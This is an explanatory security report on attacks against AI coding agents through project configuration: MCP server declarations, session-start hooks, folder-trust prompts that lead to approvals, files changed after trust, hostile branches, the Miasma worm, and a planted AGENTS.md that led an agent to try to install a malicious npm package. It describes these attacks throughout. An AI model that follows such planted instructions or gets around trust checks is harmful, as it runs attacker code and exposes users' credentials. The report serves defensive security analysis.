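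In 2025, Liu and colleagues tried this on nine combinations of agent and editor, including GitHub Copilot, Cline, Windsurf and Zed. The attacker's command ran in eight of them. Cursor was the exception, and the researchers suspect it rejected chained commands in that one file. They still consider it vulnerable through other configuration files.

The models often left out a download command if its web address looked out of place, but accepted it when the address resembled the software's name. As with poisoned skills, they had no way to identify the owner of a plausible address.

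Approval prompts gave limited protection. With automatic approval off, the developer had to approve between one and five actions, depending on the product. Cline could show four prompts, only one of which concerned the hostile change. With automatic approval on, most products required no approval. Of the 64 survey respondents who used automatic approval, 49 understood the risk, and 44 of those said they would or might keep using it.

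Microsoft and ByteDance confirmed the vulnerability.

### Cursor and Windsurf

Two product flaws let an attacker change the MCP configuration without even one approval.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) describes a flaw in Cursor that was fixed in version 1.3.9. Cursor asked the user before its agent edited a dotfile (a type of hidden file often used for configuration), but not before the agent created one. If a project had no `.cursor/mcp.json`, a prompt injection could lead the agent to create the file and name a program in it, which Cursor would then run. Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, found that Cursor saved and acted on the agent's suggested changes to this file before the user accepted them. SecurityWeek gives the flaw's severity as 8.6 out of 10.

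CVE-2026-30615 affected Windsurf, another AI code editor. According to its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026), when Windsurf 1.9544.26 processed a hostile web page, instructions on the page could change the local MCP configuration and register the attacker's server, which then ran without any further action by the user. The entry lists no fixed version, and OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists all versions as affected. Windsurf seems to have become Devin Desktop. The changelog from Devin (2026) lists a fix for a different flaw in workspace settings on 16 September, but none for this flaw between late September and early December 2026. An earlier release may have fixed the MCP flaw, but this is unconfirmed.

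Both attacks are examples of technique AML.T0081 in ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *Modify AI Agent Configuration* defines the technique as changing an agent's configuration files so that the change outlasts a single agent and affects every agent that shares the files. The technique includes switching off security controls, as in the Cline demonstration. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes a separate technique, AML.T0080, which targets an agent's memory or conversation history. The two overlap because a file such as `CLAUDE.md` can serve as both memory and configuration.

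OX Security found weaknesses similar to Windsurf's in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but only Windsurf's received a CVE in this group. The other products asked the user at least once before changing the MCP configuration. Their vendors don't count the result as a vulnerability because the user explicitly allowed the change, even if the user doesn't know what the new configuration does.

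## What does a user agree to when trusting a folder?

Vendors apply much the same reasoning to whole projects. Once a user trusts a folder, vendors treat whatever its configuration does as something the user allowed. But the user may not learn from the trust prompt which programs will start, or that their approval also covers changes other people make months later.

### From code editors to agents

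Code editors had this problem before agents did. An editor that only displays text can open a hostile project safely, but modern editors also run build tasks, debuggers and extensions, and a project's settings can influence what those do. In 2021 Microsoft added Workspace Trust to Visual Studio Code. The editor asks whether the user trusts a folder. If the user doesn't, the editor opens it in Restricted Mode, which disables tasks and debugging and limits the project's settings but still lets the user read and edit the code.

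Zed, another code editor, starts every project in a restricted mode. According to Zed's *worktree trust*, the editor doesn't start a project's MCP servers or language servers (programs that analyse code for the editor) until the user chooses to trust the project. Servers that the user installed for all projects start as usual. An icon in the title bar warns that the project is untrusted. The user can click it to decide whether to trust the project, so they can wait until they need the project's tools.

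Coding agents adopted the trust prompt, but declining it can take away more functionality than it does in an editor. A programmer who declines in an editor can still do most of what an editor is for. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) points out that a user who declines in Claude Code cannot use it in that folder at all. Gemini CLI can still work in an untrusted folder, but without the project's servers and custom commands. When declining rules out using the agent, a user's acceptance may show little more than that they wanted to use it.

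### One acceptance, four agents

In May 2026 Adversa AI published TrustFall, a test of how much a user triggers by accepting one trust prompt. Adversa researcher Rony Utevsky prepared a project with two small configuration files, one declaring an MCP server and the other approving that server in advance. In Claude Code 2.1.129, pressing Enter at the trust prompt started the server with the user's full access to the machine. The earlier fix for CVE-2025-59536 had only made servers approved this way wait until the user accepted the prompt.

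The attacker's whole program can fit inside the server's declaration, so there is no separate script for a reviewer or scanner to find. The server can have an ordinary name such as "linter", the term for a tool that checks code for mistakes. Once the server has started, Claude Code opens normally and shows no sign that another program is running.

A project's list of pre-approved tool calls is a less direct route for an attacker, because the list has no effect until the model makes one of those calls.

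After Anthropic rejected the report, Adversa AI tried the same attack on Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It worked on all three. Adversa regarded the behaviour as a shared convention and decided that reporting it to each vendor as a separate bug no longer made sense. The table compares the prompts as of May 2026.

| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list the project's servers? | Default answer |
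|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor's command-line agent | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

All four tools defaulted to acceptance, so a user who pressed Enter out of habit agreed. Gemini CLI gave the user the most information, but it listed the servers by name, and the attacker chooses the name. A user who sees "linter" in the list knows that a program will start but not what it does.

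Showing the full command would be more useful, but only if the user can see all of it. Adversa AI later described an attack called DeepJack, in which a link opens Cursor's dialog for installing an MCP server. The command is too long to fit in the visible field, so the user may approve it without seeing the hostile part.

### What Claude Code's prompt leaves out

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust prompt included a warning that a project's `.mcp.json` could execute code. Users could trust everything, trust the folder with its MCP servers switched off, or refuse. The newer prompt reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and adds that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It doesn't mention MCP servers or include the option to trust a project with them switched off.

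The word "here" in the prompt is misleading because an MCP server that starts after the prompt can read the user's login keys, cloud credentials and other projects, none of which are in the folder. The prompt does give some warning by mentioning that files may be executed. But a programmer who expects the agent to run the project's tests when asked may well not expect a program to start immediately and read files elsewhere on the machine.

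Adversa AI also compared this prompt with how Claude Code handled its permissive mode, which skips permission prompts. If a project tried to turn that mode on, Claude Code displayed a second warning in red, with "No, exit" as the default answer. It displayed no second warning if a project approved its own servers, even though a hostile server can do harm as soon as it starts, while the permissive mode does harm only if the model then takes a harmful action.

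Anthropic answered that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the red warning was an additional layer of defence on one of them. It said that lacking a similar warning for servers didn't mean a security boundary was missing. This reasonably answers whether TrustFall counts as a vulnerability, but it doesn't explain why the user should get the clearer warning about the less immediate danger.

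The main disagreement is about consent. Anthropic regards the trust prompt as the boundary for all of a project's configuration, so CVE-2025-59536 counted as a vulnerability only because the server started before the user had answered. Adversa AI doesn't dispute that boundary but argues that people can't give informed consent to something the prompt doesn't describe, and that a reasonable user would take "trust this folder" to be about the code inside it.

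An organisation can take this decision away from individual users by blocking self-approved servers through managed settings. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that his company hadn't often seen organisations do this. He added that the configuration details were hard to understand, especially for people who program mainly by instructing an AI.

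### What trust does not cover

Claude Code limits what a trusted project's settings can do. According to Anthropic's settings documentation, a project can no longer turn on the permissive mode, and it can't select auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

Claude Code also limits a project's access to the user's credentials. A project can declare a remote MCP server and specify what Claude Code should send when it connects. If the declaration refers to a variable containing one of the user's Anthropic or cloud credentials, Claude Code substitutes an empty value. Anthropic says this prevents those credentials from being sent to a server the project specifies. A project can also supply a command that generates login details for a remote server. Claude Code runs that command without the credential variables because, according to the documentation, it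 is "a command you didn't write".

These restrictions are sensible, but they are in tension with the view that a user who trusts a folder consents to its full configuration. Anthropic treats some project settings as too dangerous for folder trust to cover, so the dispute is partly about which settings those should be. Adversa AI would include the settings that approve servers. There is a good case for this, since a local server with the user's access can look for credentials on disk that Claude Code would refuse to send to a remote server.

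### Build pipelines with nobody to ask

Many teams run coding agents in build pipelines, the automated systems that test or review each proposed change on a server. No user is present in a pipeline, so an agent that would normally ask a question must either assume an answer or stop.

Anthropic's security page stated in August 2026 that trust verification was disabled when Claude Code ran non-interactively. By November, Anthropic's page on MCP support explained that Claude Code can't show its approval prompt in such runs, so it "loads project-scoped servers without asking". The same applies to programs built on Anthropic's agent toolkit and to most cloud sessions.

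Adversa AI demonstrated the consequence with Anthropic's official GitHub Action, which teams use to run Claude Code on pull requests. The action automatically approves the project's MCP servers, so an attacker needs one configuration file instead of two. The researchers put a fake secret in their own test project and ran the action on a branch that declared a hostile server. Within seconds, their collection site received all the environment variables on the build machine, including the fake secret. In a real pipeline, those variables might include keys for publishing software or changing a company's cloud services.

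In this case, a maintainer set up the pipeline and agreed to run Claude Code on proposed changes. But the maintainer could not have known what a stranger's pull request would declare, and under Anthropic's model, the prompt that should have obtained consent never appears.

How much an outsider could steal depends on the pipeline. GitHub may require a maintainer to approve a run on an outside contributor's pull request before the agent starts. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* quotes GitHub's advice to maintainers to be especially alert to changes in the files that define automated workflows. An agent's server declaration is in a different file, so a maintainer who checks only the workflow files could still approve the attack. If the pipeline gives the run no valuable credentials, the attacker can also steal much less.

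Cloud sessions are less dangerous than build machines in one respect, because Anthropic runs each session it hosts in an isolated virtual machine and keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside it. A hostile server in a cloud session can still reach whatever the session can reach, but not the files on the user's laptop.

### When the project changes after the user has agreed

Even if the prompt described every server accurately, the configuration could change after the user read it. Programmers call this flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, meaning that a program checks something once and later acts on the result without checking whether it has changed. With folder trust, the check is the user's answer to the prompt, and the use is each later time the agent starts a program from the project's configuration.

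Suppose a programmer trusts a colleague's project whose only MCP server searches the company's documentation. Months later, an attacker steals another colleague's GitHub password and changes the command that starts the server. The programmer downloads the latest changes and opens the agent. Because the folder is already trusted, the agent starts the attacker's program.

In February 2026 Mindgard reported this behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Its researchers changed the command behind a server that the user had already approved but kept the server's name, and Claude Code ran the new command without asking again. The researchers found nine other ways to exploit the same gap, which variously ran commands, leaked data or planted instructions for the model.

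In Codex, a later change to the project's configuration could start a program and, according to Mindgard, also influence settings including the sandbox, the approval policy and the model provider. Codex already calculated a fingerprint of that configuration, a short value that changes whenever the files do, but didn't use it to decide whether to ask the user to trust the folder again.

Gemini CLI's prompt listed a project's servers when the user first opened the folder, which is more than the other agents did. But once the user accepted, Gemini CLI loaded new or altered servers without another prompt. A user could therefore read the list, recognise every server on it, and still end up running one that wasn't listed.

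The attacker doesn't always need another person's account. In SymJack, which Adversa AI described after TrustFall, a disguised file copy writes hostile settings after the user has accepted the trust prompt, so the downloaded project contains none for a reviewer to find.

### Switching to a stranger's branch

Immersive Labs found a shorter attack route in August 2026. Git lets a project have several branches, or parallel versions, which all use the same folder on the programmer's machine. A maintainer reviewing a pull request often switches the folder to the contributor's branch. The folder's path stays the same, so Claude Code still treats it as trusted.

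The demonstration used a copy of Bootstrap, a popular toolkit for building websites. The hostile branch added a server named "playwright", after a common browser-testing tool, but the server's command connected to the attacker's machine. When the researcher switched to that branch and opened Claude Code, the command ran before he had typed a request, even when he hadn't signed in to an Anthropic account.

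This demonstration doesn't fit well with Anthropic's current documentation, which describes a separate approval prompt for project servers in interactive sessions. An earlier approval on the test machine or a difference between versions might explain why no such prompt appeared. In its reply, Anthropic did not dispute that the program ran. It called the behaviour "working as designed" and explained that trust covers content checked out into the folder later, including other branches. It said that protection against a malicious branch in a trusted project was "outside the threat model of the trust prompt". Anthropic also does not consider signing in to be a security boundary for local servers.

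### How Cursor and Visual Studio Code handled changes

Cursor treated a similar problem as a vulnerability. In August 2025 Check Point, the security company that also reported CVE-2025-59536, published CVE-2025-54136 under the name MCPoison. Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server but stored only the server's name, so an attacker could get a harmless server approved and then replace its command. According to Mindgard, Cursor released a fix 13 days after learning of the flaw, which had a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

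Mindgard presents its findings as the same bug as Cursor's. The comparison is strongest for Claude Code, where the researchers also changed the command of a server that the user had already approved by name. It is weaker where users approved only the folder. Cursor's users had approved a particular server, so running a different program under its name plainly went beyond that approval. A vendor that asks users to trust a folder can at least argue that their approval covered the folder's later contents.

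Visual Studio Code asks users to trust a folder and, separately, the MCP servers at issue here. In its reply to Immersive Labs, Anthropic cited the editor's folder trust, which persists when files change, as a precedent for its own design. Anthropic is right that downloading new content doesn't bring back the folder prompt. But according to Microsoft's documentation, as quoted by Mindgard, users must also confirm that they trust an MCP server when they add it to a project or change its configuration.

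### The vendors' replies and the researchers' answers

None of the three vendors disputed the behaviour that Mindgard reported. The table sets each one's reply beside the researchers' main objection to it.

| Vendor | How it closed the report | Its reasoning | The researchers' objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Informative | Trust covers the project's later contents, and teams should rely on pull requests and code review | Reviewers can miss a small change to a configuration file |
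| OpenAI | Informational | The user had already trusted the project, and repeated prompts cause approval fatigue | These files rarely change, so new prompts would be rare |
| Google | Won't fix | The behaviour is intended | The prompt doesn't tell users that they are approving every future change |

Anthropic relies on code review, which works better for some teams than for others. In a company where two people examine every change to the agent's configuration, a hostile server is unlikely to reach the main branch unnoticed. But Mindgard describes a pull request that touches forty files, in which one changed word makes a server start a command shell instead of the usual program. A reviewer who doesn't know that this field starts a program has little reason to examine the change.

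The branch attack is a more serious problem for Anthropic's argument. A maintainer switches to a branch to review it and opens Claude Code to help. The hostile program runs at that point, before the review begins, so code review can't protect the maintainer. The maintainer could read the configuration on GitHub's website first, but nothing in the trust prompt suggested that this would be necessary.

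OpenAI's worry about approval fatigue is legitimate, since people who see too many prompts stop reading them. OpenAI also pointed out that several developer tools might each ask about the same change. Mindgard replies that server and hook definitions usually stay the same for months, so most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. Mindgard didn't measure this, and a maintainer who reviews many branches would see more prompts than most. Its argument is still persuasive for files that start programs, but much less so for instruction files, which teams may edit often.

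Immersive Labs proposes tying approval to the contents of the files, so that the prompt reappears whenever executable configuration changes. It concedes that some users would click through a warning about a legitimate change, and they would presumably do the same for a hostile one. Even so, a warning that a stranger's branch has changed `.mcp.json` gives a maintainer a specific reason to inspect the file, which the original prompt can't do.

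The objection to Google's position applies to all three vendors. People join and leave a project, and a user who trusts its current contributors can't limit that trust to them. Mindgard argues that if vendors intend consent to permanently cover changes by anyone who can edit the project, they should state that in the prompt. Vendors could do this without changing how trust works, but more people would probably decline if the prompt spelled out those terms.

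A dialog can also let users choose how long their approval lasts. LangChain's *HookTrustScreen*, part of a toolkit for building agents, lets users approve either a hooks file's current contents for one session or the workspace permanently. With the first option, a programmer trying out an unfamiliar project can allow its current hooks without approving later changes. Closing the dialog counts as a refusal.

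### What has changed since

Anthropic has tightened several checks since TrustFall, mostly by making more things wait until the user trusts the folder. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, Claude Code ignores a project's approval of its own servers in an untrusted folder and lists those servers as awaiting approval. The same page implies that the project's approval counts once the user trusts the folder, which is the situation TrustFall exploited. A user's private settings file can also approve servers. Before version 2.1.207, Claude Code accepted those approvals even in a folder the user had never trusted, but it now normally waits for the trust decision.

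Two changes in Anthropic's changelog follow the same pattern. On 30 October 2026, the `/ultrareview` command began checking folder trust before running Git. If this is the cloud review command that Manifold Security found vulnerable in September, a hostile archive can no longer cause it to start a program before the user trusts the folder. Since 6 November, when a user gives Claude Code access to an additional folder, the user must trust that folder separately before it can register plugin sources.

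By August 2026 Codex also asked about each project hook, though not, as Datadog found, about local MCP servers.

Anthropic's changes protect users more before they accept the trust prompt and in folders they haven't accepted. But the changes don't make Claude Code prompt users again when a trusted project's configuration changes, and Anthropic still defended that design in the reply Immersive Labs published in August.

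## How exposed are projects, and have real attackers used these routes?

Anthropic's argument for lasting folder trust depends on people noticing hostile changes to a project's configuration. In June 2026 a worm called Miasma made such changes in more than a hundred public projects, and a week later most of those projects still contained its files.

Most of the attacks described so far are demonstrations that researchers ran on their own machines. They show that an attack can work, but not that anyone has used it. For example, nobody had reported exploitation of GitSpawn when Manifold Security disclosed it. Surveys of public projects count the settings that would help an attacker, whether or not one has tried to use them.

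### Risky settings in public projects

For *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner and colleagues at Red Hat found 9,295 GitHub repositories through topic labels, mentions of configuration files in READMEs, plugin marketplaces and 30 curated lists. They dropped 3,065 with no agent component, 1,633 with only instruction files, and 1,322 with a single kind of component and fewer than five skills. After they removed duplicates and failed scans, 3,171 remained, of which 511 were collections of skills and 2,660 were assembled setups with at least two kinds of component.

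Of the setups, 409 (15.4%) had at least one of three security exposures. Some had more than one, so this table's rows overlap.

| Exposure | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with that kind of component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Skill that pre-approves broad tool use | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |

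An MCP declaration is unpinned if it names a package but not a version. The harness usually starts such a server through a package runner, which can download whichever version is current. An attacker who takes over the package can publish a new version, which the harness may then run. Because nothing in the project has changed, a reviewer would see no difference in the configuration, and a trust prompt tied to the files' contents wouldn't reappear. The runner may reuse a cached copy, which would delay the attack.

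A broad permission might allow any Python program to run, which in practice allows anything a Python program can do. A skill's preapproval in Claude Code is more limited, lasting only until the user's next message.

These figures count declarations in project files and don't show that an attacker has touched any of the 409 projects. Kapner and colleagues checked the documentation to see what the declarations meant, but they didn't observe any of them taking effect on a user's machine. A user may never start the server, an organisation's policy may block it, and a team may have good reasons for a broad permission. The researchers also searched for projects in which one component could read credentials and pass them to another that sent them out. The search flagged six, all of them false alarms. Five were using a key with the service that had issued it, and the sixth was counting tokens, the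 units of text that models process.

A survey like this can also miss real attacks. None of the three exposures concerns hooks, so a project whose only problem was a hook that stole passwords would not have counted towards the 15.4%.

The search favoured projects that advertise agent tooling, so the 15.4%, like the earlier counts from this sample, is not a rate for projects in general. The search also left out projects with only an instruction file and couldn't cover companies' private code. A project with three users counted as much as one with thousands. Kapner and colleagues gave no confidence intervals because the sample was not random.

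Configuration scanners can misread what a permission allows. The researchers had to withdraw 62 findings that rested on a misread permission for `find`, a program that searches for files but can also delete them or start other programs. Claude Code's documentation says that a wildcard permission for `find` doesn't automatically approve those other uses. The auditing program had reproduced 8,435 of the 8,547 findings it could decide, but the same team had written both it and the scanner, so their agreement showed consistency rather than accuracy. The researchers have not exhaustively tested how Claude Code handles the remaining permission patterns.

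### The Miasma worm

Miasma is a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to infect more software. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* describes it as a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, an earlier worm whose code a group called TeamPCP published in May 2026. On 1 June, security companies disclosed that Miasma had infected 32 of Red Hat's packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Toulas (2026) reports in *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware* that the attackers got in through a Red Hat employee's GitHub account.

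On 3 June the worm infected another 57 npm packages and began changing GitHub repositories directly. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that the same change appeared within 49 seconds in five repositories belonging to the developer icflorescu. The most popular was mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables on web pages. The commit message described a dependency update, but the commit added a 4.3 MB program and set up five ways for ordinary developer tools to start it.

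| File | Tool | What starts the program | Does a model have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code | The start of a session | No |
| `.gemini/settings.json` | Gemini CLI | The start of a session | No |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | Visual Studio Code | Opening the folder | No |
| `.cursor/rules/setup.mdc` | Cursor | The agent follows an instruction to run it | Yes |
| `package.json` | npm | Anyone, or any agent, runs the project's tests | No |

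Once started, the program searched for credentials to cloud services, npm and GitHub, and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories the attackers had created. If it found a token with write access to other repositories, it could use the token to infect them too.

The Cursor file was a poisoned instruction, while the session-start hooks were model-free attacks. The instruction presented the program as necessary for setting up the project, and models have trouble refusing such plausible steps. SafeDep didn't measure how often Cursor followed it.

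According to its analysis, opening an infected folder is enough to run the program. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* adds that most of these tools first show a one-time trust prompt, so a stranger who had just cloned mantine-datatable would have had a chance to refuse. Existing contributors were more exposed, because many had presumably trusted the folder long before, and Claude Code doesn't show the prompt again when they download the latest changes.

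### Why the counts of files and tools differ

Published figures for Miasma range from four planted files to 15 targeted tools, mostly because researchers counted different things. SafeDep counted five launchers in the mantine-datatable commit. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, found four launchers and the program itself in a commit to Microsoft's Azure/durabletask repository. That commit didn't change the test script. Across the whole campaign, SafeDep counted seven, because other infected projects also had launchers for Composer and Bundler, which install PHP and Ruby packages.

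The larger numbers count the tools that the worm's code can target. Soon after the June attacks, copies of what appeared to be its source code turned up on GitHub. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* found that the code could plant configuration for 13 AI coding tools, including Copilot, Kiro and Cline. Dataminr counted 15 by including tools that the code targets through separate configuration files, but listed only four planted files as confirmed in the wave of 5 June.

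The code also looks for branches with open pull requests and normally infects up to 10 of them per repository. Somebody is likely to open these branches soon, which suits the branch attack Immersive Labs later demonstrated. According to Tenable, the worm also searches the home folder on an infected developer's machine for AI tools' settings files and adds session-start hooks there. A hook in the user's own settings can run in every project, so deleting the infected project would not remove it.

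### Which projects the worm infected

By 5 June, SafeDep had found 123 repositories that contained both the Claude Code and the Gemini CLI hook. It checked them again on 11 June for a follow-up report, *Miasma Worm*, and found the program still present in 86 (70%). Another 16 were no longer publicly available, and owners had cleaned the other 21, most of which belonged to people or organisations that SafeDep associated with a security team. A new search found more infected repositories, which by coincidence brought the total back to 123, across 56 accounts and 665 branches. The owners included a Nigerian bank, a cryptocurrency exchange and students at the University of Chile.

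The worm was hard to find partly because it forged author details and dates on its commits. SafeDep catalogued 808 commits that introduced the worm, and all but three carried a real maintainer's name and email address. Many were backdated, some as far back as 2013, so that they blended into the branch's history. The maintainers of MeterSphere's helm-chart project removed the planted files from the main branch on 8 June, but three days later the worm was still on three other branches.

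These commits also weaken the vendors' argument that code review protects users who have trusted a folder. The attackers had stolen credentials and could push changes directly, without anyone approving a pull request. A project can require review before anyone changes its main branch, but the published worm code tries to turn such rules off temporarily if the stolen token belongs to an administrator.

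News coverage probably overstated the number of infected Microsoft repositories. On 5 June GitHub disabled 73 repositories in four Microsoft organisations within 105 seconds, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that all 73 had been compromised. But GitHub may disable a repository as a precaution, and OpenSourceMalware, which published the list, called the connection to the worm circumstantial. SafeDep named two Microsoft repositories that contained the hooks, Azure/durabletask and Azure-Samples/llm-fine-tuning. Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded affected content. Toulas reported that all 73 repositories were back by 9 June. The shutdown itself caused the most visible damage. It disabled the repository of a tool that many developers use to deploy software to Azure, and their build pipelines stopped working.

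In the best-documented case, the original theft probably didn't involve a coding agent. According to GitHub's logs, the attackers changed icflorescu's repositories with a token he had created in January for GitHub's command-line tool. SafeDep thinks they most likely stole it through a poisoned npm package in an earlier wave. He had replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May, but the January token still worked because he had not revoked the underlying authorisation. Miasma is therefore good evidence that attackers now plant agent configuration on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about how many people lost credentials because an agent loaded it, since the same worm also stole them through packages.

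### Hostile packages and fake job interviews

Other malware besides Miasma has used session-start hooks. Datadog Security Labs cite three malicious npm packages, listed together as MAL-2026-3648, that installed them for Claude Code. The hooks ran whenever someone reopened an affected project. A malicious package can already run code during installation, but a hook lets the attacker run code again at every session. If the hook is in the project's settings, uninstalling the package won't necessarily remove it.

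Attackers have also persuaded people to accept the trust prompt. In the Contagious Interview campaign, which Microsoft described and Datadog Security Labs summarise, fake recruiters convinced developers to clone a malicious project and trust it. Visual Studio Code then ran the attacker's code as a task from the project. Because an editor ran the code, the campaign isn't evidence of an attack on coding agents. But the same request would work just as well with an agent, and a job applicant told to open the project has a strong reason to accept the prompt.

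Some attacks involve coding agents without using their configuration. In August 2025, malware spread through Nx, a popular build tool, and used the Claude, Amazon Q and Gemini command-line tools on developers' machines to search for secrets. SafeDep reports that it affected 2,180 GitHub accounts and 7,200 repositories. That malware was already running on the machine and instructed the agents directly, whereas Miasma planted configuration so that an agent or editor would start its malware.

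### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

These cases mostly concern programs that a harness or editor starts. There is less evidence from real attacks about whether models obey planted text. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published by Forever Security on 22 October 2026, describes the clearest case. The company found an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine, where someone had started a coding agent. The agent tried to install `function-color`, a known malicious npm package, but Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any of its code ran.

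VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes the file as 13 KB of text that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, the file presented the installation as a step to complete before starting the user's task. This was the same kind of reasonable-looking setup instruction that researchers had been testing in the laboratory, and the agent followed it, as most of the agents in those tests had.

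The title of Forever's report also says that attackers are putting such files in Downloads folders from the web. Forever showed that a web page can save a file there, with a name and contents the attacker chooses, without the user clicking anything. But it could not determine how the file in this case reached the machine.

In Forever's own tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. The firm also hijacked Claude Code. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code began reading `AGENTS.md` in September 2026 in folders without a `CLAUDE.md`, so one planted file can now reach both products.

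Forever also reports that about half of its customers start coding agents in their Downloads folders, and it counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions there. The company sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in these numbers, and its customers may not be typical. Still, the blocked installation is unusually direct evidence, because the agent was doing real work for a real user when it acted on the planted file.

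There may be more cases like it. According to Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026), the security company JFrog reported in late October that 42 repositories contained malicious `AGENTS.md` files. The count doesn't show how many agents read the files or followed the instructions in them.

### What nobody has counted

None of these reports gives the number of people who lost credentials because an agent loaded hostile configuration. SafeDep uses GitHub stars as a rough indication of how many developers might have had icflorescu's code on their machines. His five repositories had 1,459 stars in total, but that could be higher or lower than the number of people who downloaded the code. Another hint is that one account the attackers used for storage held more than 200 public repositories of stolen data, though several of those could have come from one victim. The totals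 also don't separate people who opened an infected project from those who installed an infected package.

The rate of attempted attacks is also unknown. SafeDep counted infected repositories without knowing how many it could have missed. GitHub's code search covers only default branches and skips large files, so it could find the worm's small launchers but not the program they started. Kapner and colleagues had a defined set of repositories but weren't looking for attacks in it. Scanning every branch of the repositories in such a set for planted files would give a rate for public projects, but not for folders that people receive as archives or job-interview exercises.

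Evidence from individual machines is harder to get. If a hook runs before the first prompt, the conversation with the model contains no trace of the decision to run it, so an investigator would need records from the operating system. Datadog Security Labs recommends monitoring the programs that a coding agent starts from inside the project folder, especially before the first prompt, and recording each program's full path, parent process, working directory and environment. Git and MCP servers also start at that point in normal use, so a single unusual entry is weak evidence of an attack.

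The worm's behaviour makes such records less complete. The Miasma code that SafeDep analysed checks for common endpoint security products, including CrowdStrike Falcon and Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, and doesn't install its long-term backdoor if it finds one. The attackers may therefore have left the least evidence on the machines with the best records.

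## Does the flaw lie in the trust model or in the agent's reasoning?

Four of the five launchers that Miasma planted in mantine-datatable could start its program without any decision by a model. This looks like a failure of the trust model, the rules by which a harness decides who may instruct the agent, change its permissions or start programs. In the Downloads folder case, an agent read a planted instruction and followed it. That looks like a failure of the agent's reasoning, or how the model handles the text it receives. Researchers and vendors disagree about how much each kind of failure explains, and they give four main answers.

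### The boundary works as designed

One argument for the current design is that building a downloaded project or running its tests already runs its authors' code, with or without an agent, so a hostile hook gives an attacker little that a hostile test script wouldn't. A vendor also can't know whether a stranger's project is malicious, so the user, who at least knows where it came from, is the better judge.

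A fixed boundary also helps vendors and researchers agree on what counts as a bug. Plaskett (2026) examined Claude Code, Codex and Cursor in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, a white paper from the security firm NCC Group, and at first found it hard to tell intended behaviour from vulnerabilities. The table shows the division that emerged from past reports and fixes.

| What happens | How vendors generally treat it |
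|---|---|
| A project's code runs before the user trusts the folder | Vulnerability |
| A trusted project's settings run a script | Accepted risk, for the user to judge |
| In a trusted project, the agent escapes its sandbox or skips a required approval prompt | Vulnerability |
| In a trusted project, a prompt injection overwrites protected configuration | Vulnerability |

Vendors do act on the first row. In version 2.1.90, for example, Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code on Windows that could let it run a project's own copy of a system program, `reg.exe`, before the trust prompt appeared.

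The second row is fair only if the user made a judgement. According to Plaskett, Cursor's desktop editor had its folder trust prompt switched off by default in May 2026, so it treated every project as trusted. Claude Code does show a prompt, but the prompt doesn't list the programs that will start. The comparison with building a project is also imperfect, because a careful programmer can read the code before building it, but a session-start hook runs when they open the agent to help them read it.

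### The trust model is wrong

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) places responsibility for security on the system around the model. It argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and enforce security rules outside the model.

In this design, the model can only request actions. A separate component, the reference monitor, compares every request with a policy and allows or refuses it. The monitor and the policy belong to the trusted computing base, the set of parts that have to work correctly for the system to be secure. If an attacker completely fools the model but the monitor blocks the resulting action, the system has still worked as intended.

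The paper also requires that "external content cannot independently expand permissions". Only an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer may set the policy. Coding agents do not meet this requirement when a project's settings can approve commands or name a program to start. Although the user has agreed to trust the folder, the stranger who prepared it has written part of the policy.

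One of the paper's case studies shows the same weakness in a chatbot. A prompt injection in a web page or document added false entries to the Memories feature of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app treated these entries as the user's own preferences and from then on sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. The paper classes this partly as a failure to protect a trusted component from tampering, which also describes a mixed attack on `CLAUDE.md`.

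*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues against making the model itself one of the trusted parts and training it to refuse. It compares the model with the NX bit, a processor feature that stops memory marked as data from running as code, and is useful because it works every time. If a model correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can keep searching for the other 1%. Nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a rule, and attackers can use automated search to find inputs that look harmless but make it break one. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build a provable defence on such a component.

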